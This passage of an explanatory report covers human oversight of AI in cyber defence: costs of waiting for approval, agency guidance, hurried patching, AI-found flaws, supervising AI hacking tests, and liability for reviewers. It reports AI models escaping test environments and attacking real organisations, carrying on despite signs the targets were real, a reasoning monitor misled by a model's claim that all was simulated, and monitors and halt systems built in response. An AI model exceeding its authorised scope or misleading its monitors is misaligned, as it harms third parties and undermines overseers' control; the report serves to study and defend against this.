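| **Delay at which both choices cost the same** | About 2 seconds | About 22 minutes |

The program should isolate the laptop immediately, even if only one alert in fifty were real, because no reviewer could approve the isolation fast enough to be worth waiting for. The decision is less clear-cut for the payment server. If the analyst on call is asleep and needs half an hour to respond, waiting costs $54,000 and the program should act. A company that wants a person to make this decision at night therefore needs to pay an analyst to work overnight.

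Every approval request also affects the others. If analysts have to approve laptop isolations, the request about the payment server waits in a longer queue, so *t* rises for the decision that most needs a person. The extra requests would also make analysts more prone to approval fatigue.

The assumption of a perfect reviewer favours waiting. Suppose the reviewer wrongly dismisses one real attack in ten, and each dismissed attack does a further $200,000 of damage. That adds $18,000 to the average cost of waiting, bringing it to $45,000. Acting at once is then better, even for the payment server.

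The damage done while waiting for approval also depends on how fast the attack moves. When the security company Splunk timed ransomware in 2022, a typical sample took about 43 minutes to encrypt nearly 100,000 files, but the fastest took less than six. If approval took 15 minutes, an organisation would save most of its files from the typical sample but none from the fastest.

If a person can quickly reverse a false containment, its cost *c* falls and acting at once becomes more attractive. Suppose the $400,000 cost comes from a four-hour shutdown. If an analyst recognises the false alarm and reconnects the server after 15 minutes, the cost falls to $25,000, and acting at once costs only $2,500 on average. It is then much better to have a human on the loop, who can reverse the system's actions, than a human in the loop, who must approve them first.

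This works only if most of the harm builds up over time. If the first minute of a shutdown did more than about $245,000 of lasting damage, waiting would again be better. The hospital has this problem because reconnecting the server doesn't help a patient who was given the wrong drug while staff couldn't see her records.

The program could stop the payment server from contacting other machines but leave payments running. Suppose this prevents 80% of the damage and costs $20,000 if the alarm is false. Taking that step at once and leaving the full shutdown to a reviewer would then cost $7,400 on average, far less than either of the original choices. Before deciding who should approve a drastic step, a security team should therefore check whether a milder one would hold off the attack for 15 minutes.

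People can also decide before an attack which actions the program may take alone. The hospital's managers, nurses and security staff could agree that it may isolate any office computer and cut the records server off from the internet, but must call an analyst before cutting the server off from the wards. The program can then take the approved actions without waiting for a person. Deciding early also lets the hospital consult people who know what the wards depend on, whom an analyst could hardly reach at two in the morning.

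The drawback is that nobody looks at the particular case, and the list goes out of date. For example, an office computer may since have become the only one that prints a ward's drug charts. One faulty detection rule could also flag every laptop at once. Isolating one laptop by mistake costs $500, but isolating 5,000 would cost at least $2.5 million and stop most of the hospital's work. An authorisation should therefore limit how many machines the program can isolate before it needs a person's approval.

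A limit also helps against an attacker who sets off the defences on purpose. If the program shuts down any server that appears to be spreading ransomware, an intruder can take servers offline just by faking the signs of an attack.

### What national cyber agencies advise

Government guidance also considers impact and reversibility but doesn't quantify them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), from Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, advises organisations to let AI act alone only if its actions are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". It calls for a human in the loop for "high impact or state-changing actions". Taken literally, the two rules conflict, because isolating a laptop is reversible but also changes its state. The most sensible reading is that an organisation can approve routine steps in advance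 but must approve drastic ones individually.

The guide applies this to each stage of an attack. AI may run several response procedures simultaneously and at machine speed, but people should oversee high-impact decisions and review the AI's proposals in uncertain cases. During recovery, a person should approve destructive or irreversible changes, such as restoring an earlier version of the data. If staff restore Monday's backup on Wednesday, they may lose everything entered on the wards on Tuesday.

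The same month, the agency and its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published stricter advice on AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and preventing them from taking high-impact actions "without prior human approval". Its examples of actions that need a checkpoint include system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

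In one of the guide's invented cases, an agent that installs patches has broad access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying the record of the insider's activity. A reviewer who saw only the patch request would approve it, so the agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves that specific deletion.

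The guide also advises that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This is a safe default for patching, but stopping during an attack gives the attacker more time. An organisation has to choose the default separately for each kind of containment, using the comparison above.

The two guides are hard to reconcile on defensive work. A program that can isolate computers has powerful access, so its task is arguably not low-risk, yet the first guide encourages organisations to use AI in this way. Neither guide sets a threshold for high impact. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that organisations need "clear approval points for higher-risk activities" and should increase a system's autonomy only as they gain confidence in it.

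**Industrial systems.** Guidance is most cautious about AI that affects pumps, turbines and other physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cyber agency wrote with several partners, warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop". Models can invent sensor readings or explanations, and a problem may escalate before operators notice. A wrong decision can also injure someone, and an analyst cannot undo that afterwards.

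CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the plant for the AI to analyse, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the control network. Operators should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, and should keep practising their manual skills, as Bainbridge advised in 1983.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary security guidance that many organisations follow. The preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) lists automated lockdown among the opportunities for AI in defence. It also advises that "human review is needed to supplement AI-defense actions" when a team analyses suspicious events, partly so that the team doesn't spend time on irrelevant alerts.

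Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the draft also suggests defining the conditions for switching off AI's autonomy during a response. This would be useful if an attacker had gained control of the defensive AI itself. The guidance is not final. The project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, shows that NIST is reviewing comments and has replaced "AI" in the title with "SI", for super intelligence.

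### The risk of hurried patching

Patching involves the same trade-off over a longer period. Installing an update quickly gives attackers less time to exploit the flaw but raises the risk of breaking something. Releasing a patch also makes waiting riskier, because attackers can compare the old software with the new to find the flaw. Google reported in November 2026 that attackers now use language models for this, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

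The usual precaution is a staged rollout. Staff test the patch on a copy of the system, install it on a few machines, and extend it to the rest if nothing breaks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers without such stages, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Many couldn't start properly afterwards, so staff had to repair them by hand. An update that disables a machine is much harder to reverse than a mistaken isolation, which an analyst can undo remotely.

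A run of outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether AI was making hurried patching more common. Grantham-Philips and colleagues collected the explanations the organisations had given.

| Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** (11 November) | Email and other workplace tools | Partly a server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix |
| **Federal Aviation Administration** (13 November) | Flights across the US, for more than four hours | A malfunction in its network |
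| **JPMorgan Chase** (16 November) | Bank transfers | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| **Apple** (17 November) | App Store, music and support services | An internal update |
| **National Security Agency** (17 November) | A network for classified messages | Scheduled maintenance, or patching after an alert |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said neither AI nor AI agents caused its outage. It had begun installing the defective network fix in the summer, so that failure is hard to blame on a last-minute rush. The company did not explain what the fix was for.

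The outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) is the only one that an official has linked to flaws AI helped to find. In October, AI helped detect serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world, and authorities urged organisations to update it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true if its staff installed the patches during scheduled maintenance.

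The evidence linking AI to outages therefore consists of one official's account of one failure and reports of limited disruption elsewhere from the PHP updates. But organisations are under pressure to patch quickly. On the day the NSA's network failed, US authorities urged them to install a fix for a flaw in Java, another widely used language. The startup Calif said it had used AI to help find the flaw.

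A person who only approves an urgent patch adds little protection, because defects in a patch usually don't show until it is running. The person is more useful for deciding which systems can be patched first and for stopping the rollout if something breaks. AI can help by ranking flaws by their severity, whether attackers are already using them, and the consequences of an attack. The hospital might patch its public website within the hour, since attackers can reach it and the wards can manage without it, but test the same patch overnight before installing it on the records server.

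### More flaws than people can fix

AI has made finding software flaws much easier than confirming and fixing them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Professional reviewers checked the most serious findings before the company sent them to the software's maintainers. The checks kept false reports away from maintainers but were slow, and by the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws.

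An update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the Anthropic programme that gave selected organisations access to the model, followed in May with figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse:

- the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws, and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity;
- reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, including 1,094 that were as serious as the model had estimated;
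- Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

Anthropic sells the model, so it has reason to publicise a large number of discoveries. Few flaws had been fixed, partly because many reports were only weeks old. But reviewers had also looked at fewer than a third of the flaws the model rated as serious, so finding twice as many would have led to about the same number of fixes.

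The backlog is dangerous because attackers can use similar AI to find the same flaws. Waiting for human confirmation therefore adds risk here, as it does in containment. Sending every AI finding straight to the maintainers could reduce that risk, but unchecked AI reports have already caused them problems. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a free program that transfers data on billions of devices, ended its rewards for reported flaws in January 2026. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports in 2025 were real, and many came from people who had pasted in an AI's output without checking it.

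A small team's workload depends heavily on the share of reports that are real. If checking a report takes an hour, curl's volunteers spent about 20 hours for every real flaw in 2025. If reports were real as often as Anthropic's reviewers found, it would take 66 minutes. Whoever runs the AI should do the first check, because otherwise they can create work for volunteers with almost no effort of their own. By April, Stenberg was reporting that good submissions had largely replaced worthless ones and were arriving faster than before. That is better for curl's users, but good reports take longer to deal with because somebody has to write a fix.

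Organisations with more staff can keep up better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview in a single Firefox release in April 2026. It employs engineers who know the code and has extensive automated tests, whereas many widely used open-source programs depend on a few volunteers.

AI can also write fixes, though it has been better at finding flaws. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues in November 2026 that AI was still "not quite as good" at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. When Google introduced its AI patching agent, CodeMender, in October 2025, researchers reviewed every fix before sending it to maintainers.

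Maintainers could save the most effort by automating the confirmation of flaws. If an AI supplies a short program that makes the software crash in the way it describes, a computer can run that program and confirm the crash without a person's judgment. Fixes are harder to check automatically, because a patch can pass every existing test and still break something nobody thought to test. A maintainer with limited time will usually protect more people by reviewing a proposed fix than by confirming another flaw.

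## How closely should people supervise AI that probes computer systems?

When an AI system probes computers for weaknesses, someone other than the AI should know which systems it may access and be able to stop it within minutes if it goes beyond them. In 2026, several leading AI companies found that their tests had not met this standard.

### Permission and scope

Organisations have long paid testers to try to break into their systems, so that they can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. This is called authorised security testing, or penetration testing. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an outsider could reach its patient records. It first gives the tester written consent, with a scope that lists the systems, methods and hours it agrees to. The scope might include the public website but rule out anything that could disrupt care on the wards. A named person at the testing firm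 is responsible for keeping the test within that scope, and a contact at the hospital can stop the test.

The same action can be lawful or criminal depending on that consent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act both make it an offence to access a computer without authorisation. The tester's job allows her to guess a password on the hospital's website, which would be a crime if a stranger did it.

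Even people acting in good faith can be wrong about whether a security test is permitted. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two testers inside a county courthouse. The state's judicial branch had hired them to test its security, but county officials said the state had no right to authorise a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

Verifying permission is even harder for an AI. An attacker can claim to own a server or upload a forged contract. An AI service could ask the user to prove they control a website by placing a particular file on it, but an intruder who had already broken in could do that too.

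### Who may use strong hacking abilities

AI companies check users as well as requests. Anthropic forbids customers to look for or exploit weaknesses in a system unless they own it, have the owner's consent, or are working under a programme that invites outsiders to report flaws. Its products also block some hacking requests automatically, but people who do legitimate security work can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for adjusted access.

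OpenAI's equivalent is called Trusted Access for Cyber. When it launched in February 2026, individuals could verify their identity and companies could request access for whole teams. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave a model a "Critical" cybersecurity rating for the first time. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them "without a person guiding each step".

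An identity check establishes who the user is, but not whether the hospital has agreed to a test this week. A verified tester could use the same abilities against a client's competitor. While the tester works, software does most of the checking by screening users' requests and the model's output. Anthropic's exemption for authorised testing doesn't require a person to watch the test.

A stricter programme would tie access to a particular job. Anthropic already asks something similar of the outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards. They must give an automatic monitor the scope of each exercise, and the monitor must alert a person and end the exercise if the model leaves that scope. A verified customer could similarly upload the scope agreed with a client. The customer could still lie about the scope, but the programme would have a record of the false statement.

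Some work is off limits even with a client's permission. On 8 December, Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announced a ban on developing new ways to break widely used encryption, with automatic blocks that apply even to verified users. The hospital's consent to an attack on its own website doesn't cover everyone else who relies on the same encryption.

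### Tests that reached real systems

Developers test how well their models can hack before releasing them. In a common exercise, the model has to break into an invented company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

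One model attacked a real company with the same name as the invented target. Another published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. A third broke into an unrelated company but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, according to Anthropic's later review of the models' behaviour, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. No person intervened during any of them. The instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope, which a human tester would expect to have in writing before starting.

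Anthropic and its partner could have prevented the harm by making sure beforehand that the test environment was sealed off, or by monitoring the runs live, but they did neither. Anthropic relied mostly on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. The earliest case happened in January, about seven months before the company found it. But when Anthropic began a full review on 23 July, it identified the first three cases by the next day, so the evidence wasn't hard to find. The two victims it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

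Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Its model had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company made a configuration mistake, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Google has also confirmed that its AI entered real companies' systems during tests.

Anthropic first described its cases as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' behaviour. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view. He had called an earlier break-out at OpenAI mainly a story about containment, and in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* he drew the same lesson from Anthropic's cases.

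By September Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. When researchers reran parts of the malicious software case with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model still went ahead, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model that attacked the company with the matching name had identified its target as real but assumed it was in scope. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

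Both explanations are partly right. Anthropic believes a sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents. But in a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of the same models internet access, and it took unauthorised actions there too. An AI that tests the hospital's live website needs a connection, so it can't be sealed off.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new automatic check that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the attempt runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must confirm that the environment is sealed and that the exercise has a solution, because models that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it. Testers must also state the scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet". Models were previously told that there was no internet access,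 which gave them a reason to treat real systems as fake.

Automatic monitors can also be misled. Anthropic found that a monitor that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the malicious software case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. A person who read only the AI's account of its work could make the same mistake. Any reviewer, human or automatic, therefore needs independent evidence, such as the written scope and a record of which machines the AI contacted.

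People couldn't have done all of this monitoring themselves. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts for similar cases, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million. At five minutes each, one person would need nearly 400 years of full-time work to read them. Anthropic used Claude instead. The company also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

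### OpenAI's late shutdown

OpenAI's incident in July was much larger. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of the company's agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike the Claude models, they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, so checking the configuration beforehand might not have been enough to stop them.

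OpenAI's monitoring at the time didn't cover every run in which models used tools. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced wider monitoring and a new rule for the most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 20 September another model escaped containment and sent queries to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff didn't stop the run by hand until two and a half hours later. The human on the loop responded quickly, but that didn't stop the model. If this was one of the most serious alerts, staff should have paused the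 run two hours earlier.

OpenAI paused training its most capable models again and made two main changes. It moved frontier training and testing into offline environments, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The training system also stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed offline containment with closer monitoring when staff use a model and protection against misuse after release.

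The other change was a central halt system. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that it covers all the company's research workloads and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the halt system fails, the output stops too. In September a failed shutdown left the model running, so this is an improvement. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act. With September's timings, the model would still have run for 18 minutes before anyone acknowledged the alert.

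Stopping first makes more sense in training than on the hospital's records server, because a false alarm costs mainly time and computing power.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argues that structured safety documentation should be required before training continues on any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. This gives people time to examine the set-up, but September's escape shows why they also need a working way to stop the run.

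### Supervising a test at the hospital

Suppose the hospital's tester leaves an AI agent running overnight. If she has to approve each command, she will probably start checking them less carefully. In Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands. She could instead decide how closely to supervise each step based on what it might damage.

| What the AI is about to do | Suitable oversight |
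|---|---|
| **Probe a sealed copy of the website with no patient data** | The AI works alone, and the tester reviews the record the next day |
| **Probe the live website** | An automatic monitor stops anything outside the scope and alerts the tester, who stays on call |
| **Enter the live records server through a weakness it has found** | The tester approves the step, if the scope allows it, and warns the hospital's contact first |
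| **Contact a system outside the scope** | The network blocks it until that system's owner consents |

The tester can't approve the last step, however skilled she is, because the system belongs to someone else. If the AI finds a route from the hospital into a supplier's network, she has to stop and report it. Blocking the connection in advance is safer than relying on the AI to recognise where the hospital's systems end, which the Claude models failed to do.

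### When the attacker is the human in the loop

All these arrangements assume that the AI's supervisor wants to protect the system's owner. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which the supervisors were the attackers. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to get into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The AI did most of the work, and people made a few important decisions, including when to move from studying a target to attacking it.

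The attackers had people approve the riskiest steps, and those people understood the work and could refuse to go on, but this oversight protected the operation rather than its victims. The attackers had also told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were doing defensive testing, a claim an AI can't easily check.

A rule that only required human approval for hacking would therefore not have helped. The victims needed someone independent of the user to protect them. Anthropic did this by detecting the campaign and banning the accounts, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

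### Do access rules slow defenders?

The main objection to strict access rules is that they hold back the people who protect systems, while criminals can lie on an application or use a model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI currently gives defenders a temporary advantage, and that they should have advanced models before strong attack abilities become widely available. A tester who waits a month for access loses part of that advantage.

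Some evidence suggests that the rules hinder researchers. Researchers reported that OpenAI's programme had revoked their limited access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. Anthropic admits that its new encryption safeguards may block permitted work, including the design of new encryption and some research in number theory. It expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but most sessions don't involve encryption, so cryptographers could be blocked far more often.

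Supporters of strict access can reply that a defender who is wrongly refused loses time but can appeal, while the victim of an attacker who is wrongly approved may lose data permanently. Much routine defence, such as sorting alerts and installing patches, also doesn't require an AI that can break into other people's systems. This reply is strongest for attacks on live systems and weaker for a company that wants to find flaws in its own private code, because the search touches nobody else's system and a delay leaves the company's customers exposed.

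Verifying defenders before they need access would reduce the conflict. A three-day identity check hardly matters for a test planned for next month, but a hospital under ransomware attack can't wait that long. Volunteers who maintain free software may have no employer to vouch for them, so a programme would need another way to verify them, such as checking their public record of work on the project.

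## Who is responsible when the human reviewer gets it wrong?

Rules that require human review usually make the reviewer responsible for the result. An Illinois therapist who uses AI for support work must take "full responsibility" for it, and under Anthropic's policy the qualified person who reviews a recommendation remains responsible for what the patient receives. Neither rule settles who compensates a harmed patient. Courts decide that mostly under ordinary negligence law, looking first at what the clinician did. The clinician's employer often pays, and the software's developer is usually the hardest to hold liable.

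### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. Elish argues that the person closest to a complex automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, despite having had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, adds in a summary that the moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense, whereas a car's protects the driver.

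A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 partly fits this description. An Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was in control, and federal investigators criticised how the company oversaw its drivers. But they also found that Vasquez's phone had distracted her throughout the trip, so she was not simply a scapegoat.

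It would be unfair to blame an adviser in the Polish employment service for the program's mistakes if her manager had prohibited her from overriding its decisions. How much blame a reviewer deserves depends on whether she had a realistic chance of catching the error, and her approval alone doesn't show that she did.

### A clinician follows wrong advice

Suppose a clinic's AI system drafts a plan that puts a patient back on a drug that once made her ill. Her psychiatrist approves it, and she ends up in hospital. To win a malpractice claim, she generally has to prove that the psychiatrist owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. The dispute would mostly be about the breach. The court would ask whether a reasonably competent psychiatrist could have approved the plan, so showing that the plan was bad would not be enough.

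English courts decide whether a doctor was negligent using two tests, named after the cases that established them. Under *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. *Bolitho* adds that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies the tests to diagnostic tools. A doctor who relies on a tool endorsed by a body such as NICE, which evaluates treatments for the NHS, starts in a strong position, but she weakens it if she uses the tool outside its intended purpose or ignores other evidence about the patient. For example, a psychiatrist who followed a tool's recommendation despite side effects recorded in the patient's notes would probably be found negligent.

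If the notes didn't mention them, and she had no other reason to ask, approving the plan may have been reasonable. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance from a group of legal experts, says a defendant in such a case would probably argue that there was no breach. If the court agreed, the claim against the psychiatrist would fail even though the AI was wrong, and the patient would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

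An employer normally has to pay for harm that its employees cause through negligence at work. An NHS trust also has a duty of care to its patients that it cannot delegate, so according to Clyde & Co it is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the AI tool was defective. It must choose suitable tools and train its staff to use them. A trust that pays a patient may be able to recover the money from the developer, especially if its contract with the developer provides for this. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) likewise advises US healthcare organisations to negotiate their licences carefully.

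NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the health service in England. In its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, it expects patients to sue the NHS organisation far more often than the AI developer. Its cover applies even if staff used AI in a way their employer hadn't approved, so an NHS doctor may have more to fear from professional discipline than from paying damages. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an opinion article from September 2026 which reports that NHS Resolution has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, and that the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, has received referrals over misuse of AI.

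The patient could sue the developer for negligence, but she would have to prove it was careless. Under strict product liability, she would not have to prove carelessness if the product was defective. But the UK's strict liability law dates from 1987 and deals mainly with physical goods. Clyde & Co suggest that it might cover AI built into a scanner but probably not a chatbot that a clinician consults. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warns that clinicians could end up with all the liability for a defective system, as New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports. The EU has extended strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. No US state has enacted such a rule for AI.

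### A clinician overrides correct advice

Suppose the AI warns that a patient may be suicidal and recommends an appointment within two days. His psychiatrist, who has known him for years, judges the risk to be low and books him in for next month. A week later he tries to kill himself.

A court would again ask whether a reasonable psychiatrist could have made that decision with the information she had. She would have a good defence if she had asked the patient about suicidal thoughts and recorded why she disagreed with the warning, but a poor one if she had dismissed the warning without reading it. The patient would also have to prove that an earlier appointment would probably have prevented the attempt.

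Berz argues that a doctor should not be liable merely for rejecting the advice of a system that is more accurate on average, because the system may not be more accurate for that patient, or more accurate than that doctor. In her view, a duty to follow the advice could arise only if regulators had approved the tool, a recognised medical body had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it gave that advice. English courts have not yet ruled on this proposal.

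The warning still makes the psychiatrist's position harder, because the patient's lawyers have a dated record of the danger and don't need to reconstruct what she should have noticed. The developer is unlikely to be held liable, since its advice was correct, unless the system had sent so many false warnings that nobody could take each one seriously. In that case the clinic might also be at fault for continuing to use it.

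NHS Resolution advises organisations to record the reasons for following AI advice as well as for overriding it, which keeps approval from being the easier choice.

Lawyers have traditionally regarded standard treatment as the safest choice. HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization* summarises an analysis by Price and colleagues, who argue that doctors take a legal risk if they reject AI advice that recommends standard care or follow AI advice that departs from it. Sara Gerke, the law professor who questioned the legal status of Nolla's prescribing system, told Medical Economics that this may discourage doctors from relying on correct but unusual advice.

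### How mock jurors judge doctors

Most malpractice claims settle before trial, so researchers have tested these predictions on volunteers who read invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which more than 1,300 laypeople decided whether a radiologist was liable for missing either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

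| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| **The radiologist used no AI** | Just over 56% |
| **AI missed the bleed too** | 50% |
| **AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong** | About 33% |
| **AI found the bleed** | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors were much harsher when the AI had got it right. Agreeing with a wrong AI gave less protection, and the difference between 56% and 50% is small enough to be due to chance. Only information about the AI's errors made jurors clearly more lenient. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people assume AI gets everything right.

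In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. Of the 142 who read that he had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result in front of him, 106 (75%) found against him. Of the 140 who read that he had looked at it both before and after seeing the result, 74 (53%) did. The study can't separate the effect of reading the scan twice from the effect of judging it before seeing the AI's result. Judging first has little proven benefit for accuracy, as the trial by Everett and colleagues showed, but it may still help a doctor in court.

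The penalty for disagreeing with AI also affects patients who never sue. Grayson Baird, a co-author, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have reason not to contradict AI, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests. A reviewer who fears this penalty will therefore wrongly override fewer of the AI's correct outputs, but will also catch fewer of its false alarms.

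*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the scenario proposed by Price and colleagues. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a cancer drug or an unusual dose five times as high, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed experts have a large say in malpractice cases. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

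| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard dose, accepted** | 5.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| **Standard dose, rejected** | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| **Unusual dose, accepted** | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| **Unusual dose, rejected** | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose departs from both the AI and normal practice, so the low scores in the second row have two possible causes. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. In 2020, Americans rated a doctor who gave the standard dose about 1.2 points higher if the AI had recommended that dose than if it had recommended the unusual one. In 2023, the difference was about 0.4. AI advice may have come to matter less to potential jurors, though the two studies recruited people through different companies.

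Doctors who rejected unusual advice and kept to standard care gained no clear protection from doing so, contrary to the traditional view. German doctors rated accepting unusual advice as highly as accepting standard advice. But all these participants read a short description and judged alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together, and an expert could explain why five times the normal dose is dangerous.

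**Blame for the AI itself.** An AI system can't be a defendant, so any blame that jurors assign to it has to fall on someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide fault for harm caused with generative AI between the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. When participants assigned some fault to the AI, the researchers looked at how they divided the fault when they had to do it again without the AI.

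One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the same person assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell even though none of the blame could now go to its product. In 71 of the 97 cases where the AI had been given some blame, part of that blame moved to the victim, the user or both. Much of this came from participants scaling up everyone's share in proportion. When the researchers allowed for that, the victim or user still received extra blame in 26 of 95 cases.

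This gives Elish's idea some support, because the user is often the person nearest the machine. But the invented cases included a weight-loss plan and deleted business files, not a professional who had approved an AI's output, so jurors might treat a psychiatrist differently.

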